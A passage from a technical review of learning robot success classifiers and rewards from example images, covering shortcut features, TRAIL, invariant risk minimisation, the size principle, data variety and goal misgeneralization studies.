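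The networks still relied on the simple feature in another synthetic dataset, where it allowed at most 95% accuracy while each complex feature allowed 100%. Training several networks and combining them didn't reliably help, and neither did *adversarial training*, which adds deliberately altered inputs.

By this measure, the lamp is a simpler feature than the mug's position. A threshold on the image's total brightness may be enough to detect the lamp. Checking that the mug is within 5 cm of the coaster's centre takes two thresholds even if the learner knows both positions, because the mug can be too far to the left or to the right. Working out those positions from pixels makes the check harder. A classifier could therefore rely on the lamp even when the mug separates the two sets better.

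It is less certain how often this happens with ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the earlier evidence came from partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They define one rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can do harm even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, if some groups of images are harder for the model than others. A classifier might then judge the mug less accurately on a busy tablecloth than on a plain one, even if the user photographed it equally often on both.

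Simplicity bias also limits what general-purpose regularisation can do. Techniques that force the discriminator to be smoother or simpler will weaken its reliance on the task cue more than on the shortcut if the shortcut is simpler. Żołna and colleagues, who make this argument, tried one such technique, spectral normalisation. It did slightly better than the unmodified method but still failed when the scene contained irrelevant objects.

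### Nuisances the robot can change and nuisances it can't

If a robot can change an irrelevant feature that the classifier rewards, it will do so, as when it turns on a lamp for extra reward. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) gives another example, in which a classifier tells cows from camels by the landscape behind them. If that classifier guides a camera operator who can move the camera, the operator may end up filming parts of the scene with no animal in them.

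The robot can't gain reward by exploiting an irrelevant feature that it can't change, but the feature can still obscure the reward for the task. If a scratch on the gripper appears in every image from the robot but in almost none of the success photographs, the classifier can rely on the scratch so heavily that progress on the task barely changes the reward.

The size of this effect depends on how the method turns the discriminator's output $D$ into a reward. Żołna and colleagues use

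$$R=-\log(1-D)=\log\!\left(1+\frac{D}{1-D}\right).$$

With equal numbers of images in the two sets, $D/(1-D)$ is the density ratio. In the first row of the table above, the mug alone gives a ratio of 19 when it is on the coaster and 0.053 when it isn't. The corresponding rewards are 3.0 and 0.05. If the scratch divides every ratio by 1,000, the rewards become 0.019 and 0.00005. The finished task still scores higher, but the gap is less than 1% of its original size.

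VICE uses $\log D-\log(1-D)$, so in theory the scratch subtracts the same amount from every score and leaves the gap at 5.9, but only if the network has learned both cues. If the network already separates the two sets perfectly by the scratch, it has almost no error left, so further training will teach it little about the mug.

Żołna and colleagues tested a fixed reward of 1 for every frame of a demonstration and 0 for every frame from the robot, which is what a discriminator would give if it had found a perfect shortcut. On the basic lifting task, the robot eventually earned about half as much as with their own method. With the two extra blocks, it earned less than 5 points out of a possible 200. The robot probably would have learned nothing if its replay buffer hadn't also contained the demonstrations, which allowed actions leading toward demonstrated states to gain value.

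SQIL uses the same two rewards but beat RCE in the 2024 tests by Ablett and colleagues, perhaps because their learner received numerical positions instead of camera images.

### Making the discriminator forget its shortcuts

Żołna and colleagues propose task-relevant adversarial imitation learning (TRAIL), which builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Like VICE, GAIL uses a discriminator, but it trains the discriminator on demonstrations. TRAIL adds two *constraining sets*, one from the demonstrations and one from the robot's episodes, which should not differ in any way relevant to the task. If the discriminator can still tell them apart, it must be using irrelevant features.

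The simplest source is the start of each episode, before the demonstrator or robot has done anything. TRAIL uses the first 10 frames of every demonstration and every robot episode. In tests on two tasks, any number from 1 to 20 worked well, and performance gradually declined with more frames. Recordings of random movements in both settings worked about as well, but they require extra data.

Let $s_E$ and $s_A$ be batches of ordinary images from the expert and the agent, and $\hat s_E$ and $\hat s_A$ batches from the constraining sets. The usual objective is

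$$G(s_E,s_A)=\sum_i \log D\big(s_E^{(i)}\big)+\log\!\big[1-D\big(s_A^{(i)}\big)\big],$$

which is high when the discriminator classifies well. TRAIL maximises

$$G(s_E,s_A)-\mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy}(\hat s_E,\hat s_A)\ge \tfrac12\big]\;G(\hat s_E,\hat s_A).$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the discriminator correctly identifies 80% of the demonstrations' early frames and 70% of the robot's. Its accuracy is 75%, so the second term applies and training lowers its accuracy on those frames. Once the accuracy falls below 50%, the term becomes zero. Without this condition, training would continue until the discriminator got every early frame wrong, which requires relying on the shortcut as much as getting every one right does.

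TRAIL also ends an episode when the discriminator's score has stayed above that episode's median for 10 steps in a row. This *actor early stopping* keeps the robot's successes rare among the negatives. If they were common, the discriminator could no longer use task completion to distinguish the demonstrator from the robot.

TRAIL matched the human demonstrators on all four simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations for each: lifting a block, stacking blocks, a stacking task with a banana, and insertion. Plain GAIL failed, even though nobody had introduced a shortcut on purpose, and GAIL with early stopping failed completely on insertion. A learner that received the simulator's true reward solved only the lifting task, so the discriminator's more gradual reward evidently also helped the robot explore.

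In the next test, the gripper was dark in the demonstrations and light on the robot, or the reverse. GAIL with early stopping got worse at lifting, although the training images varied randomly in brightness, contrast and colour saturation. TRAIL did better than the demonstrators.

The two extra blocks made the largest difference. The table gives the approximate best reward, out of 200, in the first 12 hours of training. *Augmentation* means random changes to the training images, such as cropping, rotation and altered brightness.

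| Task | Augmentation | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | yes | 165 | 155 |
| Lift | no | 115 | 165 |
| Lift with two extra blocks | yes | 30 | 180 |
| Lift with two extra blocks | no | 5 | 10 |

On the plain task, early stopping was enough. With the extra blocks, the constraining sets made the difference, but only in combination with augmentation.

Two checks support the explanation that the discriminator had memorised the blocks. GAIL with early stopping did much better when the robot's training episodes began with block positions copied from the demonstrations, because the positions no longer distinguished the demonstrator from the robot. Żołna and colleagues also recorded 25 new demonstrations that were not used to train the discriminators. TRAIL's discriminator scored them about the same as the old ones. The other discriminator gave the old demonstrations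 scores approaching 1 but misclassified the new ones as the robot's behaviour, with scores below 0.5.

One variant combined a small discriminator on top of random image features with early stopping. It was the only method besides TRAIL to beat direct imitation of the demonstrators' actions on the task with extra blocks, though it still did clearly worse than TRAIL. Random features apparently make shortcuts harder to find. RCE's image encoder also had random, untrained weights, which may have given it some of the same protection.

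### Applying this to photographs of outcomes

A set of success photographs has no early frames, so the user would have to photograph each scene before the task as well as after it, with the same lamp, tablecloth and camera but the mug off the coaster. If the discriminator can't distinguish these pictures from the robot's early frames, it can't be relying on the lamp.

This would work only for nuisances that are visible beforehand. If the gripper hangs above the mug in every photograph of the finished task, "before" pictures won't show that the classifier is using the gripper. The constraining sets could also make the discriminator ignore features it needs. If the mug starts on the left in the user's pictures and on the right in the robot's, its position separates the sets, and the reversed loss would train the discriminator to ignore that position. Żołna and colleagues accept that other kinds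 of task may need other constraining sets, but they expect even sets that capture only some of the nuisances to help.

Early stopping is easier to carry over because it needs no extra pictures. It would also reduce the slowdown in the robot's learning that Tsao and colleagues measured when they mixed successes into the negatives.

*Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2021) also uses images recorded while nobody attempts the task. Its discriminator first compresses each image, with a limit on how many bits of information the compressed version keeps about whether the image came from the expert's setting or the robot's. If each source supplies half of the images, 1 bit is enough to identify the source with certainty. The limit is close to 0 bits for images in which nobody attempts the task and just under 1 bit for the demonstrations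 and the robot's attempts.

They argue that a limit of 0 bits for everything would be too strict because progress on the task also reveals the source. If the mug is on the coaster in every success photograph and in 5% of the robot's images, its position alone carries 0.86 bits about the source, and a discriminator held to 0 bits would have to discard that position. The lamp, which is on in 50% of the success photographs and 10% of the robot's images, carries only 0.15 bits. The looser limit therefore doesn't exclude it, so the stricter limit on images without the task has to.

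### Penalising unreliable cues

Another approach assumes that shortcuts are less stable than the features that matter. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows that stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Grass predicts cows well in both countries, but not equally well, whereas a cow's shape identifies it in both. To use this difference, the learner needs *condition labels*, which record the session, room or camera that each image came from.

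Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a way of describing images, $\Phi$, for which one and the same classifier, $w$, is the best possible in every condition $e$:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

Here $R^e$ is the average error in condition $e$. The problem is hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty in a practical version called IRMv1:

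$$\min_\Phi\sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2.$$

In this version, $\Phi$ produces the score itself, and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient shows whether the error in one condition would fall if every score there were slightly larger or smaller. If a cue is more reliable in one session than another, scores based on it should be more confident in that session. No single level of confidence suits both sessions, so the penalty is positive.

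Suppose a user collects equal numbers of success examples and comparison images in each of two sessions. A classifier that uses only the background to tell them apart is 95% accurate in the first session and 75% accurate in the second. One that uses only the mug's position, which the camera doesn't always show clearly, is 80% accurate in both. The table compares these two classifiers, each with its confidence fitted to the pooled data. The error is the log loss summed over the two sessions.

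| Cue | Session 1 | Session 2 | Pooled accuracy | Error | Penalty, before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 75% | 85% | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Mug position | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1.00 | 0 |

Ordinary training on the pooled data favours the background. Even a classifier that uses both cues will follow the background when the two disagree. With the penalty, position becomes the better single cue once λ exceeds about 3. In a third session where the background is right only 10% of the time, a classifier that follows the background would be 10% accurate, while one that follows position would still be 80% accurate.

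### What pooled examples can't reveal

Without the session labels, no method could reach this conclusion from the two cues alone. If the cues make their mistakes independently, pooling the sessions gives the same mixture as if the background had been right 85% of the time in each session, so the pooled data no longer contain the evidence that the background was unreliable.

Inventing the labels afterwards doesn't solve this. If the split is random, the background is right about 85% of the time in both halves, so its penalty is close to zero. Arjovsky and colleagues also warn that splitting on an arbitrary variable can create false relationships and destroy the real one. In the example, grouping the images by whether the background cue was right gives the background accuracies of 100% and 0%, while position stays at 80%, so the penalty rejects the background. Grouping them by whether the position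 cue was right makes the penalty reject position instead, so someone has to know which grouping makes sense.

Recording the session of each photograph takes little effort, but it isn't enough when the comparison images come from somewhere else. The penalty compares how well a cue separates successes from comparison images within each condition. If the user photographs successes in two different kitchens and the robot practises only in a laboratory, the background perfectly separates the successes from the robot's images in both sessions. The background then appears to be a stable cue, so the penalty doesn't discourage the classifier from using it. To prevent this, the robot would have to practise in the kitchens too, or the user would have to supply pictures of the unfinished task in each kitchen.

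### Invariance penalties in reward learning

Ovinnikov and Buhmann added the IRMv1 penalty to the discriminators of GAIL and of a close relative of VICE, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). They tested it on simulated walking robots, with 10 demonstrations each and measurements instead of images as inputs. With AIRL and a learner that reuses old experience, the true reward rose from 361 to 2,010 for the four-legged Ant and from 2,356 to 4,213 for the two-legged Walker2d. The spread for Ant was ±2,171, larger than the gain. With that learner, results were better with the penalty for all four robots under both methods.

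The penalty did not consistently help on their navigation task, although they report that it did. With two discriminator updates per round, plain GAIL scored −22,320, and the four versions with a penalty scored worse, between −27,169 and −32,414.

They also say that IRMv1 needs no explicit condition labels if the data come from varied demonstrations or from many stages of training. This seems inconsistent with how the penalty works, because a single unlabelled pool gives only one gradient, which is zero for the background classifier in the example above. The penalty may still have helped by discouraging overconfident scores in general.

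Treating successive stages of training as the conditions could even do harm. As the robot improves, the mug becomes less useful for distinguishing the robot's images from the success photographs, while a lamp that the robot can't reach remains as useful as before. The penalty would then lead the classifier to ignore the mug and rely on the lamp.

A year later, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann did keep the demonstrators' data in separate groups in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024). They created the variety by adding random noise to some of the demonstrators' actions. After learning a reward, they changed the robot's body mass and used that reward to train a new policy from scratch. The table gives the true reward the new policies earned, with AIRL as the underlying method. The smoothness penalty is a standard alternative that needs no condition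 labels.

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,788 | 5,108 |

The learned rewards clearly transferred better with the invariance penalty than with no penalty. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, though, the smoothness penalty did about as well, so the group labels may have added little there. Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the penalty's strength separately for each robot, which they name as the method's main practical limitation.

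An appendix reports that the penalty had no significant effect when the discriminator and the policy were trained together. VICE trains them this way, and the 2023 paper had found its gains in that setting. In both studies, the irrelevant feature was how the demonstrator moved, and neither tested lighting or background.

### How many conditions does the penalty need?

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that IRM can need a large number of conditions. The proof assumes that each image is a linear mixture of stable features and nuisance features, and that the learner has unlimited data from every condition. IRM then recovers the right classifier only if there are more conditions than nuisance features. With fewer, its best solution uses nuisance features, and in some cases a classifier based on them alone has a lower error than the right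 one.

Suppose the lamp and the tablecloth each predict success with a strength that varies between sessions, with equal noise. The strengths are 3 and 1 in the first session and 1 and 3 in the second. Neither cue is stable, but their sum has a strength of 4 in both sessions, so IRM would not reject it. In a third session with strengths of 0 and 1, the sum's strength drops to 1, and no other combination of the two cues is equally strong in all three sessions. Ruling out two irrelevant cues therefore takes three sessions, and ruling out twelve would take thirteen.

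Arjovsky and colleagues had already given a similar requirement of $d-r+d/r$ training conditions for inputs with $d$ dimensions and a description $\Phi$ of rank $r$. With 20 dimensions and a rank of 10, that is 12 conditions. They consider this pessimistic and report that two conditions were often enough in their experiments. One experiment used handwritten digits coloured red or green. Colour predicted the label better than the digit did in both training conditions, though by different amounts, and the relation between colour and label reversed in the test condition.

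Others have had less success with coloured digits. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used the original code and divided the data into conditions in two different ways. IRM did no better than ordinary training either way, while a classifier given grey digits worked perfectly. If no two labels shared a colour, colour identified the label in every condition, so the penalty would not have discouraged relying on it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also ran the test with colour as the stable cue, and found that IRMv1's average performance failed most clearly in that version.

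Rosenfeld and colleagues have a stronger objection for images that mix their features non-linearly, as photographs do. They construct a classifier that agrees with the right one on all but a tiny fraction of the training data, so its IRM penalty is close to zero. But in any condition sufficiently unlike the training conditions, it behaves almost exactly like one trained on pooled data without the penalty. If the shortcuts reverse there, it is wrong nearly every time. The same argument applies to several later variants of IRM.

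This proves that the objective doesn't rule out such a classifier, though training might not find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the user could avoid the problem by collecting data across the full range of conditions in which the classifier will be used. Ordinary training on the pooled data would then probably do just as well.

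## How many examples are needed, and does their variety matter more than their number?

A dozen success examples from different settings can teach a learner more about what matters in a task than a thousand from a single setting. The number of examples still matters because some irrelevant features stay constant by chance in a small set. Variety can also mislead the learner, for instance when two features always change together or when the examples vary in ways that the comparison set doesn't. Few experiments have tested the effects of number and variety on learning from success examples, so much of the evidence comes from experiments in training policies.

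### What a small set leaves constant

Suppose every photograph of the finished task has 100 irrelevant features, such as whether the lamp is on and whether the blinds are open. Each has two equally likely values and varies independently of the rest. After the first photograph, each later one has an even chance of repeating a given feature's value. The expected number of features that are still constant after $n$ photographs is therefore

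$$100\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^{n-1}.$$

If each of 100 irrelevant features has an independent 50% chance of appearing in any photograph, then on average about 6 of them will be the same across five photographs, and about 0.2 across ten. The number of photographs needed grows slowly with the number of features. Bringing the expected number of constant features below one takes 8 photographs for 100 features and 21 for a million.

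Features with a rare value need more photographs before they vary. If each of the 100 features has one value that appears in only 10% of scenes, about 35 of them stay constant across ten photographs, and it takes 59 photographs to reduce that number to an average of 0.2.

Even a feature that varies can be split unevenly by chance. In ten photographs, about 11 of the 100 evenly balanced features will split 8 to 2 or worse. If such a feature is balanced in the comparison set, an 8 to 2 split makes scenes with the more common value score four times as high as the others. In 100 photographs, about 6 features will split 60 to 40 or worse, and a 60 to 40 split makes those scenes score only 1.5 times as high. With ten photographs, about 10 of the 4,950 pairs of features will also be perfectly linked, like the lamp and the blinds in the earlier example.

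These figures assume that every feature takes a fresh value in every photograph. If the user takes a thousand photographs in one session and never touches the lamp, they count as one photograph for the lighting. They may count as a thousand for the mug's position if the user moves the mug each time. Five sessions of 200 photographs count as five for the lighting, so there is a 1 in 16 chance that the lamp was in the same state throughout.

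The size of a published example set can therefore be misleading. For the door and hammer tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues picked their 200 examples from the last 50 observations of each demonstration, so many of the examples probably show nearly the same moment. Ablett and colleagues collected the examples for their real tasks in under a minute. If their learner had used images, those examples would have counted as only one example of the room's lighting.

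### Why repetition favours a narrower task

Repeated examples can push the learner toward the wrong task. Suppose the user only wants the mug on the coaster, and the lamp is on in half of all possible successes. The learner is comparing this task with a narrower one, "mug on the coaster with the lamp on". If the user picks successes at random, each photograph has an even chance of showing a lit lamp under the broader task, but must show one under the narrower task. Five lamp-on photographs are therefore $2^5 = 32$ times as likely under the narrower task.

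In general, let $|h|$ be the number of different outcomes that count as success under task $h$. The probability of a particular set of $n$ random examples is

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid h)=\begin{cases}1/|h|^n & \text{if all the examples are successes under } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Psychologists who build Bayesian models of concept learning use the term *size principle* for the resulting preference for the smallest task that fits the examples. One lamp-off photograph is valuable because the same formula gives it probability zero under the narrower task, which eliminates that task no matter how many lamp-on photographs came before.

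Initial scepticism about the narrower task only delays the error. If the learner initially treats that task as 100 times less likely, seven lamp-on photographs are enough to make it the more likely one, since each photograph doubles its relative odds and $2^7 = 128$.

The size principle also separates the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their variety. A learner inferring how far along the table the mug and coaster may stand might compare the shortest stretch of table that covers all the examples with a stretch 10 cm longer.

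| Stretch covered by the examples | Number of examples | Odds against the longer stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 5 | 32 to 1 |
| 10 cm | 20 | about a million to 1 |
| 40 cm | 5 | 3 to 1 |
| 40 cm | 20 | 87 to 1 |

Spreading the examples out makes the learner more likely to accept positions beyond them, while adding more examples within the same stretch makes it less likely to. The second effect is correct if the user chose positions at random, because 20 random positions are unlikely to all fall within 10 cm unless the task requires it, but it is wrong if the user just kept working at one end of the table.

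All of this depends on *strong sampling*, the assumption that the user draws each example independently and at random from the set of successes. Under *weak sampling*, a process unrelated to the task picks the scene, and someone then records that it is a success. Every task that fits the examples then explains them equally well, so five successes with the lamp on don't change the odds between those tasks. Successes that a person marks in the robot's own recordings are closer to weak sampling.

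Photographs from a single session fit neither assumption, since the user chooses successes on purpose but doesn't choose the lighting anew for each photograph. A learner could allow for this, though standard success classifiers don't. If a learner assumes a 10% chance that all the photographs share one lighting condition, five lamp-on photographs have probability $0.9/32 + 0.1/2 = 0.078$ under the broader task, so they favour the narrower task by only 13 to 1. Adding more lamp-on photographs can never raise the odds above 20 to 1.

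*Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) found that people don't apply the size principle consistently either, even when the experiment makes strong sampling explicit, though they follow it more often then. A user may therefore not realise how much weight a learner could give to a feature that happens to be the same in every photograph.

A neural network doesn't compare a list of tasks in this way, but the ideal density ratio has a similar effect. If every photograph shows a lit lamp, the ratio gives dark scenes a score of zero.

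### How many examples the experiments needed

The main methods have used anywhere from 80 photographs per task in one version of VICE to 10,000 success states in another. Eysenbach and colleagues tested most directly how many are needed, by giving RCE fewer than its usual 200 examples on three simulated tasks. It did about as well with 100 examples for reaching, 20 for pushing a puck and only 1 for opening a drawer. These results are averages over five runs, which the paper doesn't plot separately, so some runs may have gone much worse.

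They also tried replacing the whole set with new examples every 100,000 training steps. This didn't change performance, which suggests that 200 examples were more than enough for the tasks they tested.

One example was enough for the drawer partly because of how the experiment scored success. The full set of examples varied only in how far the drawer was open and in the position of the gripper, which moved with the handle. With one example, the robot had to reach that exact state, and reaching it opened the drawer. The score was the distance the drawer moved, so it didn't depend on whether the robot had learned that other distances would also count as success.

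The pushing task was similar. The examples showed the puck at random places in a square 0.1 simulator units (presumably metres) on each side. The score was how far the puck travelled toward the goal, so a robot that aimed for a single point in the square would still have scored well.

Reaching looks like the easiest of the three tasks for the arm, yet it needed the most examples. The paper's appendix describes only versions of reaching that use camera images, where the object's position or size changed in every episode. If the test used one of these, the learner had to find the object among thousands of pixel values, which would explain why reaching needed more examples.

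None of these counts carries over to a new task, because each depends on what the learner observes, what varies in the scene and what the experimenter measures. None of the three tests changed an irrelevant feature to see whether the score for success changed with it, so a robot could open a drawer after one example and still have learned nothing about which features to ignore.

### How staging decides what counts as success

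Someone has to arrange each success example, and how they do so determines which features vary. In a simulator, a few lines of code set the position of every object. The table shows how Eysenbach and colleagues arranged the examples for six tasks, again assuming that the units are metres.

| Task | What varied across the examples | What was always true | Narrower task that also fits |
|---|---|---|---|
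| Open a drawer | How far it was open | Gripper touched the handle | Open it and stay at the handle |
| Push a puck | Its place in a 10 cm square | Gripper touched the puck | Push it and stay in contact |
| Lift an object | Its height, from 8 to 12 cm | Object was inside the gripper | Hold it at that height |
| Close a box | Nothing that the paper mentions | Lid was on, with its handle inside the gripper | Close the box and keep hold of the lid |
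| Put an object in a bin | Its place in the bin | Object was inside the gripper | Hold it in the bin |
| Clear the table | Gripper's position, over about 40 by 40 by 28 cm | Object was gone | None that involves the gripper's position within that space |

The ambiguity described earlier for the drawer affects all of the first five tasks, because every example includes contact with the object. The problem is clearest in the bin task. A person who asks for an object in a bin presumably wants the robot to let go of it, but no example shows the object after the robot has released it. Letting go could therefore lower the learned score. The experiment couldn't reveal this, because it measured only how far the object moved toward the centre of the bin.

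The size principle suggests that such a constant can influence a learner more than a lamp can. Suppose the gripper touches the puck in 1% of the arrangements that would satisfy the user. A learner that assumes the examples were sampled at random would then favour "with contact" by 100 to 1 after one example and by 10,000 to 1 after two.

Contact may also have helped the robot learn. It has to touch the handle before it can pull the drawer, so a score that rises when the gripper reaches the handle could guide it there. Removing contact from the examples would make them more accurate but might make the robot's search longer.

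In the clearing task, the gripper's random positions cover the whole space, so a cleared table can score well wherever the gripper is, even if some positions are more or less common than in the robot's images.

Someone who photographs a real task can do the same by taking some pictures with the arm still at the object and others after it has moved away. The pictures need to vary in whatever the user would otherwise do the same way every time.

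### Games where two goals fit the same rewards

Researchers have studied in more detail how policies choose between features that fit the training data equally well. This evidence is indirect because these policies learn actions from a reward rather than from a set of success examples.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

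In the replication *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, only 3.63 percentage points more than a simple routine that kept running and jumping to the right. Often the coin was just in the agent's way. The levels differed in many other respects, but none of those differences distinguished "get the coin" from "go right".

A little variety in the coin's position had a large effect. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin, and higher percentages helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) instead widened the range of positions, and an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

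Tasks differ in how much variation they need. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and enlarged the region in successive experiments. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Another maze experiment shows that even fully varying one feature doesn't teach an agent which of the others matters. In training, the target was a yellow line in a random place, so the agent couldn't rely on location. When the researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, and the network happened to rely on colour.

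The 2% result from CoinRun probably doesn't apply to success examples. An agent that ran past a moved coin missed its reward, so each level with a moved coin gave direct evidence against "go right". A success classifier can learn only from frequencies. If 2% of the success photographs and half of the robot's images show a dark room, the ideal density ratio is still 49 times as high for a lit scene as for the same scene in the dark.

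The networks inside one agent can also learn different things from the same experience. The CoinRun agent had a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given image. Since it scores states, it is the part most like a success classifier. Its score was much higher at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the policy kept going right in all 114 trials that reached the wall, but the critic's score peaked just before the wall. If a policy and a critic trained together can differ like this, results from policies are only a rough guide to what a success classifier would learn.

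A training method can also make better use of a few unusual examples. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), an adversary chooses levels in which the current policy earns much less reward than it could. In most cases, it chose levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one far more often than chance. In one maze game where only 1% of the available levels distinguished the two goals, all the methods of this kind learned the right goal, while ordinary random sampling led to the wrong one. The adversary needs the true reward to find these levels, so a user with only success examples can't apply the method directly. A user who knows which photographs are unusual could still give them more weight.

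### Rooms and objects against demonstrations

The largest test of whether number or variety matters more comes from robot imitation. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), people used hand-held grippers to record over 40,000 demonstrations, and the researchers tested the resulting policies in more than 15,000 trials on a real robot. This evidence is also about policies, which were trained on full demonstrations.

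For each of two tasks, pouring water and putting a computer mouse on its mat, people recorded 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in one room. The researchers then trained 21 policies, varying the number of objects and the number of demonstrations per object, and tested each policy on 8 new objects, with five trials per object. With 8 training objects, the score on new objects passed 0.8 out of 1, and with 32 it passed 0.9.

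A second experiment kept the object the same and used 32 rooms. Training in more rooms gave better results in new rooms, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed constant. This comparison best separates the effect of variety from that of number. Using all the demonstrations from each room gave about the same result as using half. Adding rooms brought smaller gains than adding the same number of objects, so new rooms were harder to handle than new objects.

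Performance in new conditions followed a rough *power law*, so each doubling of the number of rooms or objects removed a similar fraction of the remaining error. The researchers then applied what they had learned to folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded about 90% of the time in new rooms with new objects. The researchers recommended using as many rooms as possible, such as 32, with a different object and 50 demonstrations in each.

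This fits the calculation about independent examples, since each room supplies roughly one independent sample of lighting and background. But a policy that imitates demonstrations has no comparison set, so its training doesn't directly reward it for telling one room from another. A success classifier might learn to tell kitchens from the laboratory if its photographs come from kitchens and the robot practises in a laboratory, even if the photographs cover many kitchens.

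Results from 2026 mostly support the view that variety matters more than number. *EgoVerse* (2026) held the amount of data fixed and varied the numbers of people and scenes, up to 16 of each. More scenes consistently reduced the error on scenes from other laboratories, for both folding clothes and putting a cup on a saucer. More people helped with the clothes, but for the cup, four people gave slightly better results than eight. The error measured how far predicted actions were from recorded ones, and the 2024 scaling study found that this kind of measure often doesn't reflect how well a real robot performs.

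Features also differ in how much variety they need. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites a 2024 result that backgrounds stop being an obstacle once the training data cover them well, whereas camera position remains the hardest factor. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) ranks diversity above the number of trajectories, but adds that including many tasks doesn't guarantee that the data cover the situations a policy will face.

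*Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) presents an algorithm that picks the subset of demonstrations with the highest entropy for a given size. This gave higher success rates than random selection in two simulated benchmarks and four real tasks. Choosing success photographs the same way could make results worse, because the most varied subset may not match how often features appear in the robot's images.

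### When more variety does harm

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case of variety making a policy worse. They trained a policy to follow written instructions on simulated tasks in which the camera position was irrelevant. They raised the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. Camera position therefore revealed the task, and success on new pairings of task and camera position fell to zero.

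Their explanation starts from how large robot datasets come about. Separate laboratories each record a few tasks with their own cameras, and someone pools the results. To measure how strongly an irrelevant feature $v$, such as the camera position, then predicts a relevant one $u$, such as the object's position, they use *normalised mutual information*, which is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large collections with no cameras or object positions in common, it equals

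$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of each feature within each collection, measured as entropy in bits. With one camera and one object position per collection, $C=0$ and the link is perfect. With four equally common values of each feature in each collection, $C=8$ and the measure falls to 0.33.

The shortcut remains even though the measure falls, because the camera still identifies with certainty which collection an image comes from, and so which four object positions are possible. This is 1 bit of information in both cases, and the measure falls only because it divides that bit by a larger total. The collections have to overlap to remove the shortcut completely.

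Overlap alone isn't enough either, although a second formula in the paper implies that it is. Its upper limit on the link reaches zero when both collections contain the same values. But suppose one collection uses camera A in 90% of its recordings and, independently, object A in 90%, while the other uses camera B and object B just as often. Both collections contain both cameras and both objects, yet across the two, 82% of the images from camera A show object A. As with the lamp, the collections have to match in how often each value appears as well as in which values appear.

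The experiments support the general advice. Xing and colleagues tested three kinds of policy on pairs of simulated collections, each with its own range of camera angles and its own object positions. At first, all three policies failed completely when one collection's angles were combined with the other's positions, but they had some success when the ranges of angles were wider or closer together. More object positions helped the two policies that received written instructions but not the one that worked from images alone.

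The researchers also tested a remedy on a real robot arm. People recorded one object only from the first camera and another only from the second, and the trained policy often relied on the camera view instead of the instruction. The researchers scored this reliance on a scale where 0 means no reliance.

| Training data | Reliance on the camera | Success on swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
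| Plus a third object, recorded from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus artificial images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object connected the two collections and eliminated the shortcut, even though nobody had recorded either of the original objects from the other camera. The extra recordings also made the dataset larger, and the paper doesn't report adding the same number of recordings without connecting the collections. But the artificial images helped without any new demonstrations, which suggests that breaking the link between object and camera mattered more than the amount of data. For success photographs, if the user had photographed the cork coaster only by day and the slate one only by lamplight, the equivalent would be a third coaster photographed in both conditions.

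Too much variety in how people move can also hurt performance. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) varied the shapes of the demonstrated paths, including on a real robot arm with 100 demonstrations per setting. Performance rose and then fell as the shapes became more varied, and the best amount of variety was lower when there were more demonstrations. Success examples contain outcomes but no paths, so this particular problem doesn't apply to them.

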